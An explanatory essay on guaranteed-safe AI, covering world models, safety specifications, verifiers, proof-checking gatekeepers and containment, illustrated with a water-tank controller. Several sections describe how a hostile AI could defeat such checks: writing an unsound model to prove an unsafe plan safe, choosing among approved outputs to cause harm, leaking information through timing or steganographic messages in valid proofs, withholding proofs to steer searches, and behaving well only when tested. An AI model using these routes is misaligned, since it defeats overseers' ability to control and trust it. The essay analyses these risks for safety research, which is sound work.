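# Guaranteed-safe AI and its dependence on tractable world models and verifiers

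## The parts of a guaranteed-safe AI system

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. An AI system produces a plan, a program or a controller for a machine, and that output takes effect only after a checker has shown that it meets a written safety requirement. The checker uses a mathematical model of the world to reason about consequences, so whatever it shows holds relative to that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Seventeen people wrote this position paper, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification, the field of computer science from which the method comes.

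Developers mostly judge the safety of AI systems by trying many inputs and looking for bad outputs. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want a safety guarantee that covers every case the world model allows, including cases nobody has tried. They also say the method does not depend on how the AI was made. That would be a large advantage if true, since developers cannot fully read the inner workings of the neural networks they train.

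### Proof over all cases

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property the system should have. The output is yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools provide a proof with a yes. Chip designers routinely use formal verification. In software, the usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites for its strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

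A water tank is an example small enough to verify by hand. The tank holds 5 litres at the start, and the level must stay at or below 10 litres for three steps. At each step, a controller adds 0, 1 or 2 litres, and between 0 and 2 litres drain away. The model doesn't specify the exact amount drained or assign probabilities to the possible amounts. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it means the verifier must show that the level stays within the limit for every amount in the range.

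Suppose the controller proposes to add 2 litres, then 1, then 1. The drain might take 0.3 litres at one step and 1.72 at the next, so there are infinitely many possible runs and they can't all be tested. A proof can cover them all at once. Draining never adds water, so each step raises the level by at most the inflow. Starting from 5, the level is at most 7, 8 and 9 after the three steps, and the plan passes. For the plan 2, 2, 2, the bounds are 7, 9 and 11. That plan fails, and the counterexample is a run in which nothing drains.

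Suppose an engineer had tested the plan 2, 2, 2 on a real tank where the amount drained at each step varies evenly and independently between 0 and 2 litres. The tank overflows only if less than 1 litre drains over the three steps, which happens in one run out of 48 on average. Twenty test runs would therefore have about a two in three chance of showing no overflow. If leaves then block the outlet, every run of the plan ends at 11 litres, whatever the earlier tests showed. The drawback of requiring a proof is that, even while the outlet is clear, the verifier rejects this plan, which causes no overflow in 47 runs out of 48.

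### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition also allows sets of models and specifications, or probability distributions over them. The verifier checks the plans, programs or actions of an AI called the core AI system.

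The **world model** is a mathematical description of what may happen in the world after a given output of the core AI system. For the tank, it consists of a permitted range for the drain and the rule that the next level equals the present level plus the inflow minus the drain. The definition is demanding because the model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the safety specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. A sound overapproximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the real outlet always passes between 0.5 and 1.5 litres, a range from 0 to 2 is cautious but sound. If rain can fall into the tank, the model is unsound, and 2 litres of rain would raise the level under the approved plan to 11 litres even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using overapproximation for people too, since nobody can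 model them both accurately and legibly. The model would specify a set of things each person might do, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would give, from black-box simulators up to models proved sound against the laws of physics.

The **safety specification** is a formal statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. In the tank example, the level must be at most 10 after each of the three steps. Without a world model, one could still verify facts about the controller's outputs, such as that it never adds more than 2 litres, but not whether the tank overflows. More ambitious specifications include probabilities and comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. For example, one in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller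 harms somebody who would have come to no harm had the AI done nothing. Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

The **verifier** is the procedure that establishes whether an output or a system meets the specification relative to the world model. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states how the pieces fit together:

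- A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic model, and a larger set expresses nondeterminism.
- A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1.
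- A verifier V computes or estimates that value, and may return a range instead of a single number.

A guaranteed-safe system consists of these four parts, provided that V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the tank, ψ can be 1 if the level stays at or below 10 in every case the model allows, and 0 otherwise. The only permissible value is then 1.

The items in that list relate to the real world only through the model m. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, this lower bound is 97 per cent for the tank's three steps and 37 per cent for a hundred steps. The value of ε has to come from outside the model, because no proof inside the model can establish it.

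### Certificates and the gatekeeper

Checking that a plan is safe can be simple even when finding a safe plan is hard. A certificate is a record that a small trusted program can check, such as a proof or a function that bounds some quantity. For the plan 2, 1, 1, the certificate is the list 7, 8, 9. The checker does three additions and compares each result with 10. The check does not depend on how the controller chose the plan, or on whether the controller is a neural network or a table of rules.

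The proposers are therefore willing to let an untrusted AI write the proofs. Suppose the controller submits the bounds 7, 8 and 10 to get the plan 2, 2, 2 past the checker. The checker adds 2 to 7, gets 9, and rejects the certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably safe systems* that such proofs can be validated "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs [artificial general intelligences] which generated them". According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a checker for formal proofs in mathematics needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The protection covers only the step from model to conclusion, so an AI that also wrote the model could leave out the rain and prove an unsafe plan safe.

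A gatekeeper lets an output through only if it comes with a valid certificate. Depending on the proposal, the output may be a single plan, checked just before it runs, or a whole neural network, as in Dalrymple's workflow. There, developers train the network to be easy to verify and deploy it only after a checker has accepted a proof about its behaviour across all the starting conditions in the model. Verifying a network is a far larger job than checking a plan, because the proof has to cover everything the network might do.

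Dalrymple and colleagues also want protection after the system passes the check. A monitor should compare incoming observations with the world model and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. In the tank example, a float switch that shuts the inlet whenever the level rises above the certified bound would protect against the rain, provided the water already in the tank leaves some margin. A certificate can also expire after a fixed time, so the system must pass the check again or move to a safe mode.

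### The kinds of guarantee on offer

"Guaranteed" covers more than proof that harm is impossible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, distinguishes three kinds of result.

| Guarantee | What the verifier establishes | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | The property holds in every case the model allows | The plan 2, 1, 1 never takes the level above 10 |
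| Sound bound | The probability of failure is no higher than a stated figure | If the drain varies evenly and independently, the plan 2, 2, 2 overflows with probability at most 1 in 48 |
| Convergent estimate | The estimate approaches a correct bound as computation increases | Repeated simulation of the plan 2, 2, 2 settles towards 1 in 48 |

Under a specification that tolerated a 5 per cent chance of overflow, the sound bound would be enough to accept the plan 2, 2, 2. But the bound depends on a stronger model, which assigns probabilities to the drain's behaviour where the original model left it unspecified, and it does not apply if the outlet blocks.

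The convergent estimate is much weaker than the other two. It may be too low at any given moment because the computation has not yet covered the cases that matter. After twenty simulated runs, the estimate for the plan 2, 2, 2 will probably be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the user at least knows how much of the space of cases remains uncovered after a finite run. The reply to critics puts plain convergence at levels 6 and 7. Yet the definition allows an "asymptotic guarantee", so a system can qualify as guaranteed safe even when nobody can confirm that its current estimate is accurate.

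Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* is of this convergent kind. It proposes an AI that keeps track of many hypotheses about the world, each weighted by how simple it is and how well it explains the data. If any plausible hypothesis predicts that an action will cause major harm, the system rejects the action. In the tank example, it would reject the plan 2, 2, 2 for as long as the data left "the outlet is blocked" plausible. Calculating the weights exactly is intractable, so a neural network has to approximate them. Bengio hopes that the resulting bound on risk becomes exact as computing power grows. He worries most that the network will miss a plausible hypothesis altogether. Sampling from the network would not reveal the gap, because the network gives the missing hypothesis almost no weight.

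### Where the proposals came from

Most of the ideas behind guaranteed-safe AI are older than the term. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the separation of world model, specification and verifier back to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. Tegmark and Omohundro take the idea of software that carries its own proof from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Seshia and colleagues, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2022, applied the vocabulary of formal verification to systems that learn.

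Verification used to need scarce experts, but the prospect of AI doing this work made people more optimistic. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued for training AI to turn ordinary mathematical text into statements that a machine can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro then centred a safety strategy on proof, including chips that run only proven code. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* set out a research programme for ARIA, a British funding agency, and introduced the gatekeeper. According to the acknowledgements in the joint paper, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar their agendas were. The agendas have since continued to develop separately. For example, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal safety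 argument for a predictor trained in a particular way.

The proposers share a low opinion of testing as a source of assurance. Dalrymple points out that an evaluation covers only a finite set of prompts. A failure proves that a problem exists, but a clean result gives very little confidence about other prompts or about the elaborate software that users build around a model. Skilled attackers hired to break a system cannot try everything either. The joint paper adds that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. It also warns that a system could detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

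These are good reasons to distrust a clean test record, but weaker reasons to expect that proof would do better. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harmful" advice from a chatbot is very hard to define formally, so it is not clear what a verifier could have proved about ChatGPT. In their example of a self-driving car, a million safe miles are weak evidence of safety once other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, but a world model of those drivers would go out of date at the same moment. The model's advantage is that its assumptions are written down where a regulator can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using tests and proofs together.

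### Two worries

The tank example works because one line of arithmetic is enough to model the tank. Seshia and colleagues doubted early on that this would carry over to a car in rush-hour traffic, where "it may be impossible even to precisely define all the variables" that a model needs. Overapproximation is the standard way to handle what the modeller doesn't know, but a model can allow for too much. If the tank model allowed for 5 litres of unplanned inflow at every step, even a controller that added nothing would fail at the second step, and the verifier would reject every plan. Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in the co-author's reply, says that the guarantees will pertain at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The co-author accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but answers that a model can be true without being exact. The method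 depends first on whether anyone can write such a model for the settings where powerful AI would be dangerous.

The other worry is how much computation verification takes. Checking the tank took little because a single case, the one with no draining, is the worst at every step. Twenty tanks that feed one another have about 3.5 billion combinations of inflow settings at each step, and there may be no obvious worst case to check in place of the rest. Neural networks are even harder to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the verified systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the ARIA thesis, acknowledges that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and turns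 instead to certificates that an AI learns and a small program checks.

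## What it means for a safety method to be neutral about architecture

Dalrymple and colleagues write that guaranteed-safe AI "remains agnostic" about how developers produced the core AI system. If the verifier and world model together establish that the AI or its output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) sets an equally broad goal of building safety measures that can channel "any frontier AI's raw potential".

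The architecture of an AI system is its basic design. Today's language models are transformers, which are one kind of neural network. Other systems search through possible moves or follow rules that people wrote by hand. A safety method is architecture-neutral if it works equally well for all of them. This can mean at least three things, and a method can be neutral in one sense but not in the others.

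### Three senses of neutrality

A method can be neutral about the producer of an output. The checker for the water tank would accept the plan 2, 1, 1 from a language model, an engineer or a roll of the dice. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is neutral in this way because its verifier takes a policy and a world model as inputs, and not the AI's training data or design.

A method can also be neutral about whether the object it verifies is a plan, a program or a neural network. The definition covers all three, because each can serve as the policy. But the verifier has to compute something about the policy, and this is much easier for some policies than for others. An easy case is a program that adds 2 litres to a tank when the tank holds 8 litres or less, and otherwise adds nothing. Each addition brings the tank to 10 litres at most, so a tank that starts at or below 10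 litres never exceeds that level, however long the program runs.

A neural network that takes the level as input and sets the inflow would have to satisfy a similar condition. At every level from 0 to 10, it must add no more than 10 minus that level. Instead of checking two branches, the verifier must work out what inflows the network's many multiplications and additions can produce at every possible level. If this takes far more work than checking the program, the method favours programs in practice, even though its definition does not.

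The proposers don't claim to be neutral about the object being verified when it is one of the largest networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the agenda, argued that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann largely agrees, and replies in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guaranteed-safe AI does not seek guarantees about large AI models. In a comment on the post, Steve Omohundro says this difficulty is why he and his co-authors focus on gatekeepers. The large network then only produces outputs, and the gatekeeper checks them one at a time.

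Finally, a method can be neutral about the resources it needs. Somebody has to write the world model and the proofs, and if only one kind of AI makes this work practical, the method depends on that kind of AI. ARIA planned from the start to use frontier AI to help people build the gatekeeper. Such a gatekeeper could accept plans from any source and still depend on language models for its construction.

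### What survives a change of AI

These distinctions matter to anyone choosing safety research that should stay useful if developers move away from language models. Some current research depends on features that other systems may lack. For example, developers can look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, but they couldn't do this with a system that plans without words. According to *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), this method also requires the written reasoning to match the computation inside the model, a condition that no current method enforces well. A mathematical model of an electricity grid would still be useful if developers switched systems, because it describes the grid rather than the AI system.

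Dalrymple and colleagues argue that thorough testing gives developers a reason to cut corners, because it costs money each time they build a new AI system. They add that specifications and verification methods, once they exist, could be reused for new systems at a much lower additional cost.

Neutrality about architecture saves the most work when the application stays the same. A grid operator that replaces its AI five times may need only one model of the grid, whereas a company that uses one AI in five industries needs five models. How much the operator can keep also depends on what the verifier checks. A checker for plans still works if the new AI submits plans in the same format. Tools for verifying a neural network depend on the operations inside the network, so a new design may need new tools. If the new AI is bad at formal mathematics, the operator will need another source of world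 models and proofs, although it could keep using older language models for this.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that guaranteed-safe AI works for any kind of AI rests on four premises:

1. Every effect that the AI has on the world passes through the gatekeeper.
2. Whether a certificate is valid depends only on the output, the world model and the specification.
3. An adequate world model exists in a form that a verifier can use.
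4. Checking outputs against that model is affordable.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to make the method neutral about the producer. If the AI can act only through the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper's decision doesn't depend on what the AI is, an operator can swap one AI for another and keep the guarantee. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about the AI's training, goals or inner workings.

But a gatekeeper that rejects every output satisfies premises 1 and 2. The tank's checker would reject everything if its model allowed for far too much unplanned inflow. The guarantee would then hold for every architecture but be useless. Premises 3 and 4 matter most because they determine whether any useful output is approved.

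Differences between AI systems also matter for the world model and the verifier. A model of a power grid can predict the effect of a switch setting, so the method suits an AI that outputs switch settings. No comparable model exists for an AI that outputs conversation, and Ammann says the method is not promising for chatbots. The amount of work needed for verification also depends on whether the verifier checks one plan or a whole neural network.

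*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program in a non-trivial class of dangerous programs while letting all other programs run. However well it is engineered, a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs must therefore either let some dangerous ones through or reject some harmless ones. The tank example avoids this problem because it involves only a short list of plans and simple arithmetic. Proposers of guaranteed-safe AI accept that some harmless programs will be rejected, since a program without a certificate doesn't run even if it is safe. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs they would lose, which again depends on the quality of the model and how difficult proofs are to produce.

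### Containment as a separate assumption

A certificate for the plan 2, 1, 1 covers only what that plan does to the tank. If the AI can also open a second inlet valve that the model leaves out, the tank can overflow even though the certificate is still valid. Containment, or boxing, means making sure that the AI has no ways to act that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues say a core feature of their approach is that the verifier must approve any output before it affects the world. Yet they say in a single sentence that they are agnostic about both how the AI was produced and which containment methods are used. Their approach depends on working containment, which they leave others to supply. This is a substantial assumption, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had reached outside systems during tests.

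Moon and Varshney state the assumption explicitly and build a proof on it. They verified PocketFlow, a small software framework that turns a language model's outputs into actions. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure with unknown contents that may return any of four permitted kinds of action at any time. The rules allow the framework to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and run for no more than a fixed number of steps. They proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the framework never emits an action that breaks these rules, whatever sequence of actions the AI returns.

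This working software is neutral about the producer, because the proof does not depend on the AI's training or ability. It needed very little modelling of the world, since the rules concern the actions themselves. A rule against actions that injure people would require a model of the actions' consequences. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method's scope, because judging either would mean interpreting the AI's words.

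Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect available to the agent must go through the verified interface, a condition they call effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. To limit the damage from those, they recommend adding a sandbox, a restricted environment that engineers audit but do not prove secure. The guarantee also weakens as the interface permits more. If it let the agent run any command, the proof would rule out very little. The proof would hold for any AI inside the framework, but Moon and Varshney used two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write the formal specifications and proofs, so their result does not show that anyone could easily build such a system without language models.

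Some ways around a gatekeeper are less obvious than a second valve. One commenter on Ammann's post notes that an AI could send information by answering some questions faster than others, or by using more energy on some of them. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 essay about extracting useful work from a hostile AI, describes a simple remedy for the timing problem, a filter that accepts messages for ten minutes and reports the result after exactly ten minutes, however quickly the AI finished.

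How hard it is to contain an AI depends on what it can do, even if it doesn't depend on its design. Ammann limits the method to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone, since a more capable system might find escape routes that no engineer had thought to close. The method is therefore agnostic about architecture only below that level of capability.

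### The AI's choice among acceptable outputs

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even under perfect containment, an AI that can only answer questions can affect the world through its answers. A gatekeeper narrows the range of answers, but the AI usually still has some choice among them.

The tank's controller picks one of three inflows at each of three steps, which makes 27 possible plans. Only the plan 2, 2, 2 fails the check. The AI can choose freely among the other 26, and its choice carries about 4.7 bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Each of the 26 certificates is valid whoever submits it, as premise 2 requires. But the AI may choose between the plans for reasons that aren't in the specification.

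Suppose up to 1 litre of rain can fall into the tank over the three steps, and the model leaves this out. Plans that add 4 litres or less still keep the level within 10. Three approved plans add 5 litres (2, 2, 1; 2, 1, 2; and 1, 2, 2), and with the rain any of these can take the level to 11. A producer that picked at random among the 26 approved plans would choose one of these three about 12 per cent of the time, whereas an AI that knew about the rain and aimed for an overflow would always choose one.

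The certificates don't depend on which AI produced the output, but the real risk does, unless the model and the specification include everything that matters. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, also depends on the AI. The value of ε has to hold for the outputs the AI actually selects, and an AI that looks for errors in the model will raise it.

The choice can also carry a message, hidden in otherwise innocent output, to the people who see it. This is called steganography. The 2010 essay gives the example of a valid mathematical proof that also contains an encoded threat, which tricks the reader into giving the AI more influence.

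Ammann responds by requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then either give the one acceptable answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. For the tank, this requires a more exact task, such as adding as much water as is safe, as early as possible. Only the plan 2, 2, 1 qualifies. The bounds 7, 9 and 10 show that it is safe in the model. To show that it is unique, the AI must also prove that 2, 2, 2 can overflow the tank and that every other plan adds less water or adds it later.

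*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed another way to get an answer that the AI had not picked itself. The user would ask a series of AIs whether they could find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once some length worked, the user would ask about the proof's first digit, then its second, until only one proof remained. A filter would pass on only yes or no. An AI has to give the filter a real proof to produce a yes, but a no means only that the AI failed to provide one, so a group of AIs could steer the search by withholding proofs. The author relied on the threat of punishment to prevent this, but conceded after readers objected that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A uniqueness proof avoids this weakness because the checker also verifies that no other answer exists, so the AI's motives can still affect whether it answers but not which answer it gives.

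The extra security takes more work, because a proof of uniqueness has to rule out every other plan, while a proof that one plan is safe can ignore them. For one tank, a proof of uniqueness takes two lines. For twenty connected tanks, it has to cover about 4 × 10²⁸ possible plans over three steps. There may be an argument that rules out all the others together, but for many kinds of problem, nobody knows a short way to prove that a solution is the only one, even though the solution itself is quick to check.

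Someone also has to define the single best answer, which is often the judgement that people want from the AI. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked her to estimate what fraction of economically valuable work would allow formal proofs of both soundness and uniqueness. A gatekeeper can easily remove some unwanted freedom, for example by rewriting programs that behave identically but have different variable names and comments into one standard form. But two acceptable strategies for running a supply chain may differ in what they do, and rewriting cannot remove that difference.

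When requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann suggests capping the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning the number of bits it carries. In the tank example, if the task is to add exactly 5 litres safely, with no rule about timing, three plans remain and the choice carries about 1.6 bits. The AI then only has to prove that there are few acceptable answers. It isn't clear how few there must be, because nobody knows how many bits a hostile AI would need to do harm.

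Small choices also add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a user who trusts any message of up to 5 bits but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires a 10-bit reply. Splitting the question between two AIs keeps each message within the limit, but the two halves may be dangerous together. If the tank's controller submits a new plan every hour, its free choices come to about 113 bits a day. Even if there were only one possible answer each time, the controller could convey 24 bits a day by choosing whether to answer.

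Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by requiring that the AI care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over several answers. A method that is agnostic about how the AI was trained can't assume this about the AI's goals. It would have to limit the total number of bits over the whole period of use, which limits how much work the AI can do.

Uniqueness does not correct errors in the model, and it can make them matter more. The plan 2, 2, 1 is one of the three that overflow the tank when it rains, and the instruction to add as much water as is safe guarantees that the AI will submit it. An operator could write a more cautious instruction that leaves room in the tank. But to decide how much room to leave, the operator would need to know how much rain can fall, which the model leaves out.

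## When a world model can be written down formally

Adding rain to the water tank's model takes one line allowing between 0 and 1 litre to fall in at each step. It is harder to notice that rain matters and to find a limit on how much can fall. An engineer can identify and limit such influences for a tank, but it is much less clear that anyone can do so for a laboratory or a conversation. Without an adequate model, a gatekeeper will either reject nearly everything or approve outputs on false grounds.

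### What a formal model contains

A formal model needs a set of possible states, which for the tank are water levels. It also needs a rule for which states can follow each state and action, and a description of any uncertainty, either as a range of possibilities or as probabilities. The states must be detailed enough to express the safety specification. A model that tracks only the water level can't express a rule about contaminated water, however accurate it is.

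Dalrymple, in his thesis for the ARIA programme, asks for models with "rigorous formal semantics that define a state space and a dynamics". He interprets dynamics broadly, as any rule for deducing something about some observable quantities from information about others. Models of different domains must also fit together, because a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a power grid model. Teams of people have to audit the models, since every later proof assumes they are true. The modelling language must therefore suit human readers as well as verifiers.

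Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to express and a proof easier to find, though the world model loses some accuracy.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues' safety ranking of world models runs from level 0 to level 5.

| Level | World model | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | A controller trained on records from dry weeks |
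| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next level |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed | An AI that proposes many tank models, some with rain |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that an engineer has read and approved |
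| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Limits on the drain derived from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never adds more than 2 litres" |

Level 0 gives the verifier no model to use. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can understand and audit, which is hard to reconcile with level 1, and they warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. All the model-building methods they recommend aim for level 2 or above. A language model that writes readable probabilistic programs might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. How much such a learned model would need to know is a separate problem.

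"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" puts hand-written models, such as those for aircraft and self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because engineers don't usually derive a model of traffic from the laws of physics. Level 3 fits better.

Level 5 gives the most safety but applies to the fewest specifications. A level 5 proof must hold in every possible world, so it cannot establish that "the tank never overflows", which is false in a world with heavy rain. It can establish only facts about the outputs themselves, like the rules that Moon and Varshney proved for their agent framework. A single system can mix levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for the people around it.

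At level 4, the proposers rely on present-day physics being extremely accurate within certain limits. Quantum gravity, for example, lies outside those limits but appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would then require the system to stay within the limits. Building and verifying such models would take immense computation, so the proposers suggest stacking approximations, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people can learn only from data.

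### An exact definition of soundness

Dalrymple and colleagues give an exact condition for a sound overapproximation, which they call a sound abstraction. The condition uses the following parts:

- X is the set of real states, and f gives each real state a probability distribution over the next one.
- A is the set of simplified states in the model, and g gives each of these a probability distribution over the next simplified state.
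- The relation a links each real state to the simplified states that describe it.

The model is sound if f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, where f moves the real system one step, a turns a real state into the modeller's simplified description of it, and g moves the model one step. Here f ∘ a means f and then a, although many textbooks write the later step first. The sign ⪯ means that the right side must allow everything that can happen on the left.

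Suppose the tank's model records the level only in whole litres, rounded up, so 7 stands for any level above 6 and up to 7. If the controller adds 1 litre and between 0 and 2 litres drain away, the next level is above 5 and at most 8, so the model allows 6, 7 and 8. If the real level starts at 6.4 litres and 0.3 litres drain away, it becomes 7.1, which counts as 8 and is allowed. If a litre of rain had fallen as well, the real level would be 8.1, which counts as 9. The model doesn't allow 9, so it would be unsound.

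The condition is about single steps, but it extends to whole runs. If every real step has a counterpart in the model, then every real run does too, so a proof that no run of the model goes above 10 also holds for the real tank.

Soundness by itself is easy to get. A model that records only whether the tank holds more than 5 litres can be sound. But it does not distinguish 5.1 litres from 10 litres, so a verifier using it could never approve adding water to a tank that is more than half full.

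### Accuracy, exactness and people

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety guarantee often needs a model to be accurate but not exact. For example, the model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50. She also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that nobody has certified a bound on the springs' error. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can work well, but not that anyone can prove them sound.

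Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence, so they suggest using nondeterminism instead. Suppose a caretaker sometimes empties a one-litre bucket into a tank. The modeller can ignore his habits and reasons, and allow between 0 and 1 litre of extra water at each step without assigning probabilities. The guarantee then holds whether he is careless, malicious or acting on the AI's advice. A model that gave him a 1 per cent chance of pouring would be wrong if he were acting on the AI's advice, because the AI could raise that chance.

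But the range still has to contain everything he might do, and a second bucket would make the model unsound. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate a person, but added that nobody knows a good value for that number. The assumption also leaves out drugs, disease and everything else in the physical world that affects how people think.

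### The price of overapproximation

Most of the tank's plans fail once the model allows for the bucket. In the original model, 26 of the 27 plans pass. With up to 1 extra litre at each step, the worst case adds 3 litres over the three steps, so a plan passes only if the controller adds at most 2 litres in total, which 10 plans do. With up to 2 extra litres at each step, the level can reach 11 even if the controller adds nothing, so no plan passes.

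| What the model allows | Plans that pass, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| No extra inflow | 26 |
| Up to 1 extra litre over the three steps together | 23 |
| Up to 1 extra litre at each step, outlet always passes at least 0.5 litres | 17 |
| Up to 1 extra litre at each step | 10 |
| Up to 2 extra litres at each step, outlet always passes at least 0.5 litres | 1 |
| Up to 2 extra litres at each step | 0 |

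All these models can be sound for the same tank, but they differ in how much the engineer must know about it. When the model lets the caretaker pour at every step, 17 plans fail. If the engineer can show that the caretaker fills his bucket at most once, 13 of those plans pass.

The number of plans ruled out by allowing for extra inflow also depends on how strict the specification is. Suppose the tank must always hold at least 3 litres. Without extra inflow, 9 plans keep the level between 3 and 10 litres. With up to 1 extra litre at each step, no plan does, because a plan would have to add at least 4 litres in case the drain runs fast, but at most 2 in case the outlet is blocked and the caretaker keeps pouring.

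A controller that reads the level before each step can do better than a fixed plan. It could add 2 litres when the tank holds less than 4, add 1 litre when it holds between 4 and 5, and otherwise add nothing. Despite the bucket, this rule keeps the level between 3 and 8 for all three steps, and it would still meet the specification after five. At the sixth step, the level in the model can reach 11 whatever the controller does, because the caretaker can pour at every step while the outlet stays blocked. To guarantee the specification for more steps, the engineer would need a better model, such as one that limits how long the outlet can stay blocked.

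### How small errors add up

Over long runs, a guarantee depends heavily on ε, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step. A controller that acts once a minute takes 10,000 steps in about a week. Over that many steps, the lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues is about 0.99 when ε is 0.000001 and about 0.37 when ε is 0.0001.

The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the lower bound is 1 − nε, which is still 0.99 for the smaller ε but zero for the larger one. A wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, so the system may be safer than either bound.

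A figure as small as 0.000001 is hard to justify. One way would be to run the model alongside the real system and count mismatches. To be 95 per cent confident that errors are rarer than one in a million steps, an operator would need about 3 million steps without a mismatch, which takes nearly six years at one step a minute. Even then, the record would be good evidence only if conditions stayed the same. The proposers criticise test driving on the same grounds.

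Andrew Dickson, the critic Ammann answers at greatest length, expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that even short guarantees would be useful because an operator can renew them. This is only partly right, because the risk accumulates across renewals. With ε at 0.0001 per step, a guarantee for 100 steps holds with probability 0.99, but the probability that a hundred such guarantees in a row all hold is 0.37. Renewal helps if the operator finds and corrects errors in the model between periods.

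### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

Dickson's main objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while an AI acts on physical things. His example is the computer on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but they had no proof about the landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the program.

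Ammann answers that if the model soundly overapproximates the world, whatever holds in every case of the model holds in the world too. This is correct, so a proof can establish facts about physical events if the model is sound. But the claim that the model is sound is also about physical events, and people have to support it with evidence. Ammann concedes that the systems whose verified properties people rely on today are simpler than the ones her agenda needs and take a great deal of labour to build. She expects AI to make the modelling much faster.

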